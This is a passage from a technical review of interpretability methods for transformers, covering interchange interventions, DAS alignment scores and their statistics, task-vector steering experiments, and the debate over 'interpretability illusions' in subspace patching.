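which is 0.1 for lag 1 and 0.9 for lag 2 at every position from the third onwards. The second layer gathers these numbers from across the sequence. It has as many heads as there are lags, and each head reads positions at regular intervals so that numbers for different lags do not mix. The third layer averages the numbers for each lag into the score that sets its attention weights, which are proportional to exp(β × score).

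The scores in the example are 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1, lag 2 gets a weight of 0.69, and the predicted probability of 0 is about 0.65. With β = 10, the weight is 0.9997 and the predicted probability is very close to 0.9. Bayes' rule gives lag 2 a weight of 0.9998 when both lags are equally likely in advance.

Bayesian averaging multiplies probabilities, so its weights become more extreme as the sequence gets longer. The circuit instead averages the r values, so its scores stabilize, and with a moderate β it would keep mixing the lags at any sequence length. The large β in trained networks is the clearest sign of hard selection in the three studies. A network with a large β should also rely on one lag on short sequences, where averaging would predict better, so testing short sequences would help distinguish hard selection from a weighted mixture.

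The score is not a likelihood, so the circuit finds the right lag on long sequences only if the correct lag has the highest expected score. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that it does in simpler cases, such as two lags, and support the general claim with simulations.

The construction proves that a transformer can select a lag in this way, but the evidence that trained transformers do so is observational. Three-layer networks trained from scratch performed as well as the constructed one and had similar attention maps, though this similarity does not show that the scores cause the selection. Two-layer attention-only networks could not solve the task.

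An interchange intervention could test this, with 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 still as the base and 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 as the source. The source fits lag 1 better, but the most likely next state is 0 for both. In the hand-built circuit, the scores reach the third layer through the second layer's outputs at the last position. Copying those outputs from source to base should make the third layer select lag 1 and copy the base's last state, which is 1. The top prediction would then change to 1, which is not the top prediction for either input alone.

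When β is large, the constructed circuit counts as select-then-execute, but its solvers are unusually simple. Every lag uses the same transition probabilities, so T only determines which state the shared procedure reads.

### Steering between three tasks

*Task Vector Geometry* reports the most direct intervention on weighted mixing. The researchers trained six-layer transformers on rolls of biased dice and six-state Markov chains, and a 16-layer transformer on linear regression. Each network in the steering experiment had learned three tasks.

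The three task vectors form the corners of a triangle, and any point inside it is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that add up to 1. On ordinary sequences, the activations moved towards the correct task's corner as the context grew, and their weights tracked the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks. In the Markov-chain network, the weights explained 98% of the variance in those probabilities on held-out data.

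To test whether the weights affect the output, the researchers chose new ones at random and inserted the corresponding point:

h_new = μ + Σ αₖθₖ + (I − P)(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation at that position, the θₖ are the task vectors, and the αₖ are the chosen weights. P is the projection onto the plane of the triangle, so the last term preserves the part of the activation outside the plane. A DAS swap has a similar form but takes the new coordinates from a source input. The researchers made the replacement at every position so that no unchanged copy of the task remained elsewhere in the layer.

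The target was the average of the three tasks' predictions, weighted by the same weights. If task 1 gives the next state a probability of 0.8, tasks 2 and 3 each give it 0.2, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the target is 0.44. A network that selected the most likely task would give 0.8.

| Network | Measure of error | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | KL divergence from target | 0.11 | 0.03 |
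| Markov chains | KL divergence from target | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Linear regression | Root-mean-square error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The researchers compared the steered networks with a hard-selection baseline, which always gives the correct prediction for the task with the largest weight. They calculated this baseline from the true probabilities, so the network's mistakes could not increase its error. The baseline came close to the target mixture near the corners, where one task has almost all the weight, but its error grew sharply towards the middle. The steered networks stayed close to the target throughout the triangle.

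The difference in average error is smaller. In a repeat of the Markov-chain experiment, the average divergence was 0.233 without steering and 0.062 after steering to the chosen mixture. Steering to the corner for the most likely task reduced it to 0.092, about four-fifths of the improvement. Many random targets lie close enough to a corner for selection to do well, so the evidence for mixing comes mainly from targets in the middle of the triangle.

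As a further control, the researchers kept the plane but assigned the wrong corners to the tasks, to test whether the exact corners matter or whether any movement within the plane is enough.

| Corners used for steering | Divergence from target |
|---|---|
| Correct corners | 0.062 |
| Triangle rotated by 30° | 0.075 |
| Triangle rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
| Two corners exchanged | 0.143 |
| Random rotations, average of 12 | 0.143 |
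| All three corners wrong | 0.198 |
| No steering | 0.233 |

Steering with all three corners wrong still gave a lower error than not steering. This is probably because an unsteered network usually predicts according to one task, while the random targets are often mixtures, so even the wrong mixture can be closer to the target than a confident prediction from one task. The random rotations are therefore a fairer baseline than no steering, and steering with the correct corners still gave less than half their error.

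The corners do not depend on task labels either. Accounting for the current token, taking principal components of the activations, and grouping the results into three clusters gave almost the same steering error, 0.063, compared with 0.223 for random vectors of the same length.

These results are strong evidence that the later layers respond to the task variable as a set of weights, at least in these networks. The inserted states may not occur on ordinary inputs, but short contexts put activations inside the triangle, so the later layers have already processed some mixtures.

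The steering experiment does not show that the network runs three solvers and averages their answers, because a single decoder could compute the same mixture from the weights and the current token. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, two more transformer blocks are enough to look up each task's prediction and mix the results, but the trained networks may do something else.

### Damage to seen and unseen tasks

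The same researchers also trained networks on three major tasks and a pool of minor ones, then looked for parts of the activations that matter for some tasks but not others. They weakened or reversed the activations' component in the plane of the major task vectors. Separately, they did the same to the component in a subspace perpendicular to that plane. They had found this subspace by optimization on held-out data from the minor tasks.

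The table gives the increase in loss, averaged over the middle layers, as a percentage of the benefit the network normally gets from the context. At 100%, the network has lost the whole benefit, and above 100% it predicts worse than it would without using the context. The seen tasks are the three major ones, and the unseen tasks are new draws from the same distribution.

| Network | Task plane: seen tasks | Task plane: unseen tasks | Other subspace: seen tasks | Other subspace: unseen tasks | Random subspace |
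|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 | 2.9 |
| Markov chains | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 | 3.0 |
| Linear regression | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 1.9 |

Damaging the task plane mostly affects seen tasks, while damaging the other subspace mostly affects unseen ones. A linear decoder can recover context statistics from that other subspace. A single network can therefore use stored tasks for familiar sequences and context statistics for unfamiliar ones.

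This weakens a behavioural test from the two-task example, which checks whether the network can handle the new function 2x + 1, as a network that calculates slopes should. A network with both methods could calculate the slope for 2x + 1 and still rely on stored tasks for x + 2 and 3x. Success on the new function shows that the network can use context statistics, but not that it does so on the original tasks.

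The percentages show that the network needs each subspace, but not how it uses them. The steering experiment tests specific predicted outputs for the major tasks, though in networks trained on only three tasks. The evidence for the context-statistics subspace still comes only from damaging it and decoding from it. A natural next experiment would be to copy statistics from a source with a new task, as in the proposed test with 2x + 1.

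The amount of training data per task affects which method a network uses. In the main experiments, the minor tasks together made up 10% of the training data, so adding tasks left less data for each. Networks with vectors of 32 numbers switched to context statistics at about 32 minor tasks, and networks with vectors of 512 numbers switched at nearly 400. But when the researchers kept each minor task's share constant, networks continued to use stored tasks with up to 256 minor tasks, the largest number this setup allowed. The number of tasks alone therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a network will have a task variable.

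Some tasks may not produce a compact task variable. In one experiment, the hidden task was a balanced string of 20 brackets, one of 16,796 possibilities, whose characters appeared in order among random tokens. At positions that required matching distant brackets, the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the activations, while the full sequence of brackets so far explained about 97% of it. An average activation for each task would describe this network's internal state poorly, because the state keeps changing with the position in the string.

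### Comparing the three studies

| Study | Networks | Main evidence | Best-supported model | Claim left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues, few chains | Two layers, Markov chains | Swap of a whole task vector | A task variable with a shared decoder | Whether the network selects one chain or mixes several |
| Gibson and colleagues, many chains | Same architecture | Circuit tracing and attention patterns | Context statistics | Whether swapping the attention output transfers the source's answer |
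| D'Angelo and colleagues | Three layers, Markov chains with different lags | Construction, performance and attention maps | Hard selection | Whether changing the lag scores changes the selected state |
| *Task Vector Geometry*, seen tasks | Six or 16 layers, three kinds of task | Steering to chosen mixtures | Weighted mixture | Whether the network runs a separate solver for each task |
| *Task Vector Geometry*, unseen tasks | Same architectures, with minor tasks | Selective damage and decoding | Context statistics | Whether copying statistics makes the network perform a new task |

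Hard selection in one study and weighted mixing in another need not conflict. D'Angelo and colleagues observed attention concentrated on one state in networks that read sequences of 128 states. By the end of the sequence, the lag is usually clear, so the network loses little by selecting a single lag. The steering experiment deliberately gave the later layers mixtures. The two tasks also differ in what the network must select, since a lag only determines which earlier state to copy, while a different Markov chain requires different transition probabilities.

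It is still unknown whether the trained networks run only the selected solver, which is the strictest part of the select-then-execute claim. In Gibson and colleagues' memorizing network, the first feed-forward block could compute every chain's prediction for the current state, and the second block could then use φ to pick one. Alternatively, the second block could use φ and the current state to compute only the required prediction. Swapping φ cannot distinguish these cases, but copying the output of an unused solver could.

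## What a partial alignment score means

Suppose DAS finds a subspace at the query's position in the two-task network, and swapping it gives the predicted output on 78% of random held-out pairs. This is well above the do-nothing score but far from an exact abstraction. Pîslar and colleagues discuss a similar score, 70%, and say it could mean either that the causal model is mostly right or that it is a completely misleading account of the network.

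### Rescaling the score

On random pairs, the do-nothing score is 57.1%, and the highest possible score is 100% if the network solves every input. A rescaled score shows how much of the range between them the swap covers:

rescaled score = (IIA − do-nothing score) / (highest score − do-nothing score)

For an IIA of 78%, this is (78 − 57.1)/(100 − 57.1), or 49%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a similar formula for experiments that copy activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one. A score of 0 means the copy recovers none of the clean behaviour, 1 means it recovers all of it, and the formula clips values to this range. For a task swap, it is better to keep negative values, because they show that the swap does worse than making no swap. For example, a swap that scores 50% on random pairs has a rescaled score of −17%.

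The rescaled score combines two rates. Let c be the share of successes among pairs whose answer should change, and h the share of wrong answers among pairs whose answer should stay the same. For random pairs in the two-task example,

rescaled score = c − (4/3)·h

where 4/3 is the ratio of pairs whose answer should stay the same (57.1%) to pairs whose answer should change (42.9%). If the swap never spoils an answer that should stay the same, h is 0 and c is 49%. If it spoils 10% of them, c must be 62% to give the same total. In the first case the subspace often fails to carry the task, while in the second it also carries something it shouldn't, such as part of the query. Reporting c and h separately shows which is happening.

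### How precise the score is

If the 78% comes from 78 successes in 100 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 85%. After rescaling, the interval is 28% to 65%, which is too wide to show whether the swap works on most of the pairs that matter. With 1,000 independent pairs, the interval for IIA narrows to about 75% to 80%.

Pairs are often not independent, because experimenters tend to reuse inputs. Suppose an experimenter picks ten bases and ten sources and runs all 100 combinations. Eight of the sources work with every base and two work with none, so the IIA is 80%. Treating the 100 results as independent gives an interval of 71% to 87%. But the results vary only with the source, so the interval should be based on eight successes in ten, which gives 49% to 94%.

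Social scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries, where a change of leadership in one country can affect its relations with all the others. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, correct for it by allowing any two pairs that share a member to be correlated. Applied to an IIA from n pairs, their estimate is

variance = (1/n²) × Σ eₚ·e_q, summed over all p and q that share an input, including p = q

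where eₚ is 1 − IIA if pair p succeeded and −IIA if it failed. In the example with ten sources, this gives a standard error of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points if the pairs were independent. In their simulations, the correction became reliable with about 50 to 100 units, so an experimenter with only 20 inputs should collect more rather than rely on the formula.

Asiaee's framework avoids the problem by having the experimenter state a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, then draw every test independently from them. In the two-task example, this means picking each pair at random from all possible pairs instead of combining a few fixed inputs in every way. An input may still turn up twice, but one draw doesn't affect the next.

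The stated distribution is part of the claim, because changing it can greatly change the score. In one of Asiaee's experiments, the high-level model was a digit-classifying network compressed by removing half the units in one layer. The original and compressed networks agreed on 98% of tests when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, but on only 56% when the chance was 50%.

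The framework also allows for experimenters who check results as they come in. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If the experimenter checks after every 100 pairs and stops when the score looks good, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the experimenter checks. The simplest kind is very wide, giving 78% ± 26 points after 100 pairs. A better kind uses hypothetical bets against each possible value of the score and rules out a value once the bets against it would have multiplied the stake by 20. These intervals narrow quickly when results vary little. For an abstraction that was right about 99% of the time, they needed 64 tests to establish a score of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simplest kind.

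An experimenter may also want to test more inputs like those that failed. If failures seem to cluster on query 5, for example, 30% of new pairs could use that query and the other 70% could come from the original distribution. Query 5 then appears in 40% of the pairs instead of one in seven. To keep the extra failures from biasing the average score, each result with query 5 gets a weight of 0.36 and every other result 1.43. Testing this way doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tests needed. In Asiaee's comparison, two adaptive schemes needed a median of 118 and 201 tests to show that a poor abstraction scored below 70%, while random sampling needed 88.

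The two-task network is small enough for the experimenter to run all of the roughly 346,000 ordered pairs of its 588 inputs, which eliminates sampling error. The result still might not hold for another network trained from a different random start, or for another run of the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that methods for identifying the components responsible for a behaviour selected very different components after small changes in the data or settings. A range of scores over several networks and searches is therefore more informative than a narrow interval for a single network and search.

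### What can cause a partial score

A precise score of 78% still has several possible explanations. They differ in where the failures occur and in what makes them disappear.

| Possible cause | Where the failures occur | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: small irregularities in the activations tip close decisions | Scattered over tasks, queries and contexts | Repeat the search from other seeds and see whether the same pairs fail |
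| The subspace is too small | Often between particular tasks | Increase k, checking that the query stays in place |
| The site is midway through the computation | Fewer or more in neighbouring layers | Test nearby layers and positions |
| The stored variable is coarser than the task | Between tasks that the variable does not distinguish | Score each ordered pair of tasks separately |
| The network uses different mechanisms for different inputs | On particular queries or contexts | Score groups of inputs separately |
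| The causal model is wrong but often makes the right prediction | Wherever its predictions differ from those of the correct model | Add pairs on which rival models disagree |

Pîslar and colleagues found scores that look like a computation in progress. In their GPT-2 small network, which adds three numbers, they could locate each number separately up to layer 4. At layer 11 they could locate only the complete sum. In between, the partial sums had intermediate scores, and the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other two partial sums. They suggest this is because the network reads from left to right, so when it processes the second number, it has access to the first but not the third.

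An intermediate score may mean that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. Another possibility is that the layer represents each quantity to some degree on every input, and the outcome of a swap depends on which is stronger. An average score cannot distinguish these explanations. Results for individual pairs can help, because under the first explanation the same inputs should keep failing whatever they are paired with.

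An alignment can be wrong and still score well. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Wrongly aligning its first hidden unit with the first input still gives the predicted output for 15 of the 16 ordered pairs, an IIA of 94%. The do-nothing score is 75%, because replacing the first input often doesn't change the output. An experimenter who looked only at the average might dismiss the single failure as noise, but the same pair fails every time it is tested.

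A high-level model can also make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA depends only on the high-level model's output after an intervention, not on its variables, mechanisms or causal graph. A score of 78% therefore doesn't mean that 78% of the causal model is correct.

### Scores for each pair of tasks

With three or more tasks, a table of scores for each ordered pair of tasks can reveal a coarse variable. In the three-task version of the example, f3(x) = 5x + 1 mod 7, and the three tasks give three different answers for each of the base queries 0, 4, 5 and 6. If only these base queries are used, and the base and source always show different tasks, the do-nothing score is 0.

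Suppose the subspace distinguishes task 1 from the other two but has the same value for tasks 2 and 3. Copying it from a task 1 source always switches the network to task 1, and copying it between tasks 2 and 3 changes nothing. Copying it from task 2 or 3 into a task 1 base rules out task 1 but doesn't specify which of the other two tasks to run. If the later layers then default to task 2, the overall IIA is 50%, the same as for a swap that fails half the time on every pair of tasks.

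| Source task | Base task | Predicted output for base query 4 | Output with the coarse subspace | IIA with the coarse subspace | IIA with evenly spread failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| All | All | | | 50% | 50% |

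With the coarse subspace, every wrong output is the correct answer for some other task. A swap from task 3 into task 1 gives task 2's answer, and a swap between tasks 2 and 3 gives the base's own answer. If the swap were disrupting the network, some outputs would match none of the three tasks.

The table doesn't show whether the search or the network is responsible. The network may store the tasks as the corners of a triangle, and a single direction may give two of them the same coordinate. Two dimensions would then be enough to separate all three. If a larger subspace doesn't help, the network may keep the distinction between tasks 2 and 3 at another site.

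The experimenter can also rewrite the causal model to fit the failures. The new model would have one variable for whether the task is task 1 and another to distinguish task 2 from task 3, with task 2 as the default. With only the first variable swapped, this model predicts all six outputs in the table's fourth column, so it would score 100%. But because the experimenter wrote it after seeing the failures, it needs testing on new pairs, including with swaps of the second variable.

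Such a table doesn't need much data. With 50 independent pairs in each row, a true rate of 50% gives an interval of roughly 37% to 63%, and no successes puts the upper limit at about 7%.

### Combining causal models

Pîslar and colleagues combine causal models by assigning each one a group of inputs, and they use the results of swaps to choose the groups. For each candidate model, they build an evaluation graph in which every input is a node. Two inputs allow two swaps, because either can be the base. The edge between them has a weight of 1 if both swaps give the predicted output, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The average weight over all pairs of nodes is the candidate model's IIA.

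A greedy procedure then divides the inputs among the models, though the division it finds may not be the best possible. The analyst first sets a minimum IIA for each group of inputs. For each model, the procedure ranks the inputs by how well they connect to the others, then goes down the list and adds each one that keeps the group's IIA at or above the minimum. The model with the largest group keeps those inputs, and the procedure repeats with the rest. It assigns any inputs that fit none of the models to a trivial model, which has no internal steps that could be wrong.

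In an example with eight inputs and a minimum IIA of 0.4, the first model covers five inputs, with an average weight of 0.45. The second model cannot cover any of the other three because none are connected in its graph. The combined model therefore explains five of the eight inputs, or about 62%.

The method makes explicit a trade-off between what Pîslar and colleagues call faithfulness (the IIA within the groups) and strength (the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model). Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but explains nothing. Lowering the minimum IIA lets more inputs into the groups but leads to more wrong predictions. A score of 78% for one model on all inputs is a single point on this trade-off curve, and the same model might be perfectly faithful on half of the inputs.

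They tested the method on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate Boolean expressions of the form OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)). X and Y are true or false, each OP either negates what follows or leaves it unchanged, and B is "and" or "or", which makes 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with a minimum IIA of 100%, no individual causal model explained more than 50% of the inputs. A model that stores X, combined with one that stores OP₂(X), explained 75%. A model that stores OP₂, combined with one that stores OP₁(OP₂(X)), explained 88%. At a minimum IIA of 80%, every model explained all 64 inputs, whether combined or not.

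Some of these figures are less impressive when compared with the do-nothing score. Replacing X with its value from a random source changes X half the time, and X affects the answer half the time, so the answer should change in only a quarter of swaps. The same holds for the other three variables mentioned here. The do-nothing score is therefore about 75%. An IIA of 80% is only about a fifth of the way from there to 100%, so it is not surprising that every model reached it.

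An intervention with no effect can also match some of the results at 100% faithfulness. Swapping X between any two inputs on which X makes no difference should leave both answers unchanged. There are 32 such inputs, so an intervention with no effect would pass every test on half of the inputs. A second model could then cover 16 of the remaining inputs, those with the same value of OP₂(X), bringing the total to 75%. The reported 50% and 75% are therefore no better than an intervention with no effect could achieve. The 88% is better, since for those two variables such an intervention could reach only 75%.

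The addition task is a stricter test because two random inputs have the same first number only 10% of the time, so an intervention that changes nothing rarely gives the right answer. At layer 7, combined models again explained more inputs than individual models when the minimum IIA was between 90% and 100%.

Even a convincing division of the inputs would not show that the network selects between mechanisms. The analyst decides which inputs go to which model, and in the combined causal model this choice depends directly on the input, so no variable inside the network has to represent it. For example, an analyst could divide the two-task network's inputs into an "add 2" group and a "multiply by 3" group. Each description would hold within its group even if the network calculates a slope and intercept and never chooses between tasks.

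If the groups are the two tasks, the scoring also leaves out the most relevant evidence, which is swaps between tasks, because each group's IIA includes only swaps between inputs in that group. To show that the network has a selector, the experimenter has to find a site that represents the choice of task, change it, and observe the predicted change in which mechanism processes the query.

### Sorting inputs by which swaps work

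Li and colleagues use a similar graph to find out what is missing from a causal model. Their method has four steps:

1. Define the task and keep only the inputs that the network solves.
2. Find a candidate alignment for a variable, using DAS or whole-vector swaps.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output, then look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the possible connections are present.
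4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and examine the features it uses.

The third step helps distinguish structure from noise. Suppose each swap succeeds 78% of the time and failures are independent. Two inputs are then connected 61% of the time, and among 512 inputs the largest group in which every pair is connected would have only about 17 members. A bucket with hundreds of inputs therefore means the failures follow a pattern.

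Finding the largest fully connected group is generally too slow for big graphs, which is one reason the search accepts groups that are 98% connected. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs, repeatedly adds the input that keeps the group most densely connected, and returns the largest group it finds. It then removes that group and can run again on the remaining inputs.

In their main example, GPT-2 small reads six tokens, t₀ to t₅, and evaluates a logical formula. The formula's parts are:

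o₁: t₂ and t₄ differ

o₂: t₀ and t₅ differ

o₃: t₁ and t₃ are the same

o₄ = o₁ and o₂

o₅ = o₄ or o₃

Li and colleagues deliberately began with a causal model that contained only the answer, o₅. DAS aligned o₅ almost perfectly near the output, but also found an earlier site, at position 77 after layer 7, with an IIA of about 78%. Inputs at this earlier site could be sorted into two buckets, with high IIA for swaps within a bucket and low IIA for swaps between buckets. The value of o₄ was always false in one bucket and always true in the other, which suggested that o₄ was the missing variable.

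We would expect this pattern if the site stores only o₃. In that case, a swap moves the source's o₃ into the base and leaves the base's o₄ unchanged. If o₁, o₂ and o₃ are each true half the time, the swap should give the following results.

| o₄ in the source | o₄ in the base | Share of pairs | Output if the site stores only o₃ | Predicted output if it stores o₅ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
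| False | False | 56.25% | Source's o₃ | Source's o₃ | 100% |
| True | True | 6.25% | True | True | 100% |
| True | False | 18.75% | Source's o₃ | True | 50% |
| False | True | 18.75% | True | Source's o₃ | 50% |

The expected IIA is 81%, close to the observed 78%, so the middling score comes mostly from a clean signal for o₃ under the wrong label. A later search for o₃ found it at the same site, which is consistent with this explanation.

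Li and colleagues then repeated the method for o₄. DAS found an almost perfect alignment at one site and a partial one at an earlier site, where the buckets depended on o₁. They used these results to reconstruct the whole formula and concluded that the network computes (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, rather than the logically equivalent (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

In the first round, one bucket is weaker evidence than the other. When o₄ is true, the answer is true whatever o₃ is, so no swap in that bucket should change the answer, and an intervention that did nothing would score 100%. In the other bucket the answer depends on o₃, so a high score requires the swap to work. The bucket that Li and colleagues describe in the second round has a similar weakness, because o₁ is always false there, which makes o₄ false too. The separate searches that located o₃ and o₄ support the new causal model more strongly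 than the buckets do.

This matters especially for a task variable. If a site in the two-task network has no effect on the output, any two inputs with the same task are connected, because a swap between them should change nothing. Two inputs with different tasks are connected only if both have query 1. The method would return one bucket for each task, each with a perfect IIA, even though the site does not help select the task. A bucket supports a task variable only if it contains inputs from both tasks, and the experimenter should report its do-nothing score alongside its IIA.

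Two experiments on larger language models show the difference. In the first, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given ten sentences about people filling containers and had to retrieve a name from one of them. The causal model was that the network stores the position of the relevant sentence. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, but the position model worked well when the relevant sentence was one of the first three or the last, and poorly when it was in the middle. A simple rule based on position selected a group of inputs with an IIA of 90%. If those four positions are equally common, an intervention with no effect would score only about 25% on that group, so this is good evidence that the position model holds for some inputs and not others. A classifier based on the network's features selected inputs with an IIA of 98%.

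The second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, and the variable was the language spoken in a city. The alignment's held-out IIA was only 14.3%. Sorting produced groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. The high scores within each language are therefore weak evidence of what the subspace stores. The useful finding is that swaps between languages mostly fail.

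Li and colleagues note that their method needs a task and a candidate causal model, so it can refine a hypothesis but not produce one. They also note that their experiments use mostly simple hypotheses with a single variable, and that with several interacting variables there may be no large buckets to find. The search for buckets selects inputs because their swaps succeeded, which raises the IIA inside the buckets. The experimenter can reduce this bias by using the classifier to assign new inputs to buckets and measuring IIA on those. The classifier may still pick up a feature that only correlates with the cause of the failures, so the experimenter needs to find a separate site for any variable the buckets suggest and test it with its own interchange interventions before adding it to the causal model.

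## Checking that the search did not create the alignment

A high IIA from DAS shows that swapping a particular subspace changes the output in the predicted way, but not that the network uses that subspace in an ordinary run. Gradient descent keeps any direction that lowers the loss, including directions that do so only through effects the swap itself creates.

### A direction that works only during the swap

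A task swap along one direction can succeed only if the source and base have different coordinates along it and changing the coordinate changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of the direction. One part, which they call causally disconnected, varies with the feature of interest but doesn't affect any later component. The other part, which they call dormant, could change the output but has nearly the same value on every ordinary input. Because the swap moves the activation along the whole direction, a difference in the disconnected part also changes the dormant part.

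They illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. The same weights can carry a task signal. Let t be −1 for task 1 and 1 for task 2. The hidden units hold t, 0 and t, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the later layers receive the signal 2h₂ + h₃ = t. Suppose these layers run task 1 when the signal is negative and task 2 when it is positive. The base input has task 1 and the source input has task 2.

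| Hidden vector | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after swapping h₃ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after swapping along (0.707, 0.707, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the last row, the base's coordinate is −0.707 and the source's is 0.707, so the swap adds 1.414 times the direction, or (1, 1, 0), to the base. The later layers then run task 2, although h₃ still encodes task 1. The change in task comes entirely from h₂, which is zero on every ordinary input. Swapping h₁ alone or h₂ alone has no effect on the output. Yet swapping along the combined direction works for every pair, whether from task 1 to task 2 or the reverse, so its IIA is 100%, including on held-out pairs.

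Makelov and colleagues expect such directions mainly in feed-forward layers. GPT-2 small's feed-forward layers expand a vector of 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units and then project it back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to run two searches for a single direction that carries the name-position signal in the task where one person gives something to another. The first search covered the hidden units of the feed-forward layer in layer 8, which an earlier analysis had found unimportant for this task. The second covered the residual stream after layer 8, which is the full vector at the last token, to which every component adds its output.

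They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the swap. The residual stream has no direction that every later component ignores, so there they removed the part that three important attention heads do not read. The table gives the average drop in the model's preference for the correct name, with the share of answers that changed in brackets. A drop above 100% means that the model prefers the other name on average.

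| What the swap replaces | Feed-forward hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| Whole vector | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

Without the disconnected part, the feed-forward direction loses most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of it. Swapping the feed-forward layer's whole hidden vector slightly helps the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is hard to explain if the search locates something the layer had learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream because no signal at that position can bypass it. The site used in the two-task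 network, the vector at the query's position after layer 2, meets this recommendation, but the hidden units of one feed-forward layer would not.

### The reply and the remaining dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue, among other things, that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction fail. In the three-unit network, h₃ is the obvious carrier of the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect, so the signal rises from −1 to −0.6 instead of to 1.

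A DAS direction must have length 1, but this calculation uses the remainder without rescaling it. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the problem worse, but it actually lets h₃ pass. The rescaled remainder is (0, 0.894, 0.447), the swap adds (0, 0.8, 0.4), and the signal becomes −1 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 1. The misleading direction also passes. This network has only one output signal, so every direction that affects the signal has the same remainder after rescaling, and the test cannot tell these directions apart. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this small network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions.

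The reply's broader point does not depend on that example. Ordinary inputs vary the activations in disconnected directions as well as connected ones, so a direction that follows the network's real variation will often have a disconnected part. Having such a part is therefore not a fault. The evidence against the feed-forward direction is that removing its disconnected part eliminates most of its effect.

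Wu and colleagues also take an IIA of 4% to mean that the search failed, because GPT-2 small completes more than 90% of the sentences correctly. They repeated the experiment and got similar scores of 4% for the feed-forward layer and 70% for the residual stream. They object to measuring the drop in preference because a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a drop of about 50%, although the answer stays the same. However, GPT-2 small usually has a much stronger preference for the correct name, about 33 to 1, which a 46.7% drop in log-odds would reduce to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share the signal, so changing one alone need not change the answer.

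A second experiment in the 2023 paper is weaker. It tested GPT-2 XL on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that one pair is too little data, and that such a direction supports only the causal model "return the source's answer".

Both groups expect directions of this kind to be common in feed-forward layers, but they disagree about whether to call them illusions or real but unused causal structure. A layer might also contain two signals that cancel in ordinary runs and that the swap separates. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely but cannot rule it out. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The choice of word matters little for the select-then-execute claim, because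 that claim is about what sets the task in an ordinary run, and a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs cannot set it.

### Joining two directions that are both active

The part that changes the output doesn't have to be dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so the model's behavior doesn't change. A direction halfway between this neuron and the model's real direction for number makes gender appear to determine whether the verb is "is" or "are", because swapping values along it between feminine and masculine subjects also changes the activation along the number direction. The model uses the number direction all the time, so checking for dormant directions would not expose the problem.

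They call the result a parasite feature and report finding such features with DAS in two tasks, subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps that were slightly more flexible than rotations. They say the output-changing half can be, for example, a direction that adds a constant to the result of a calculation.

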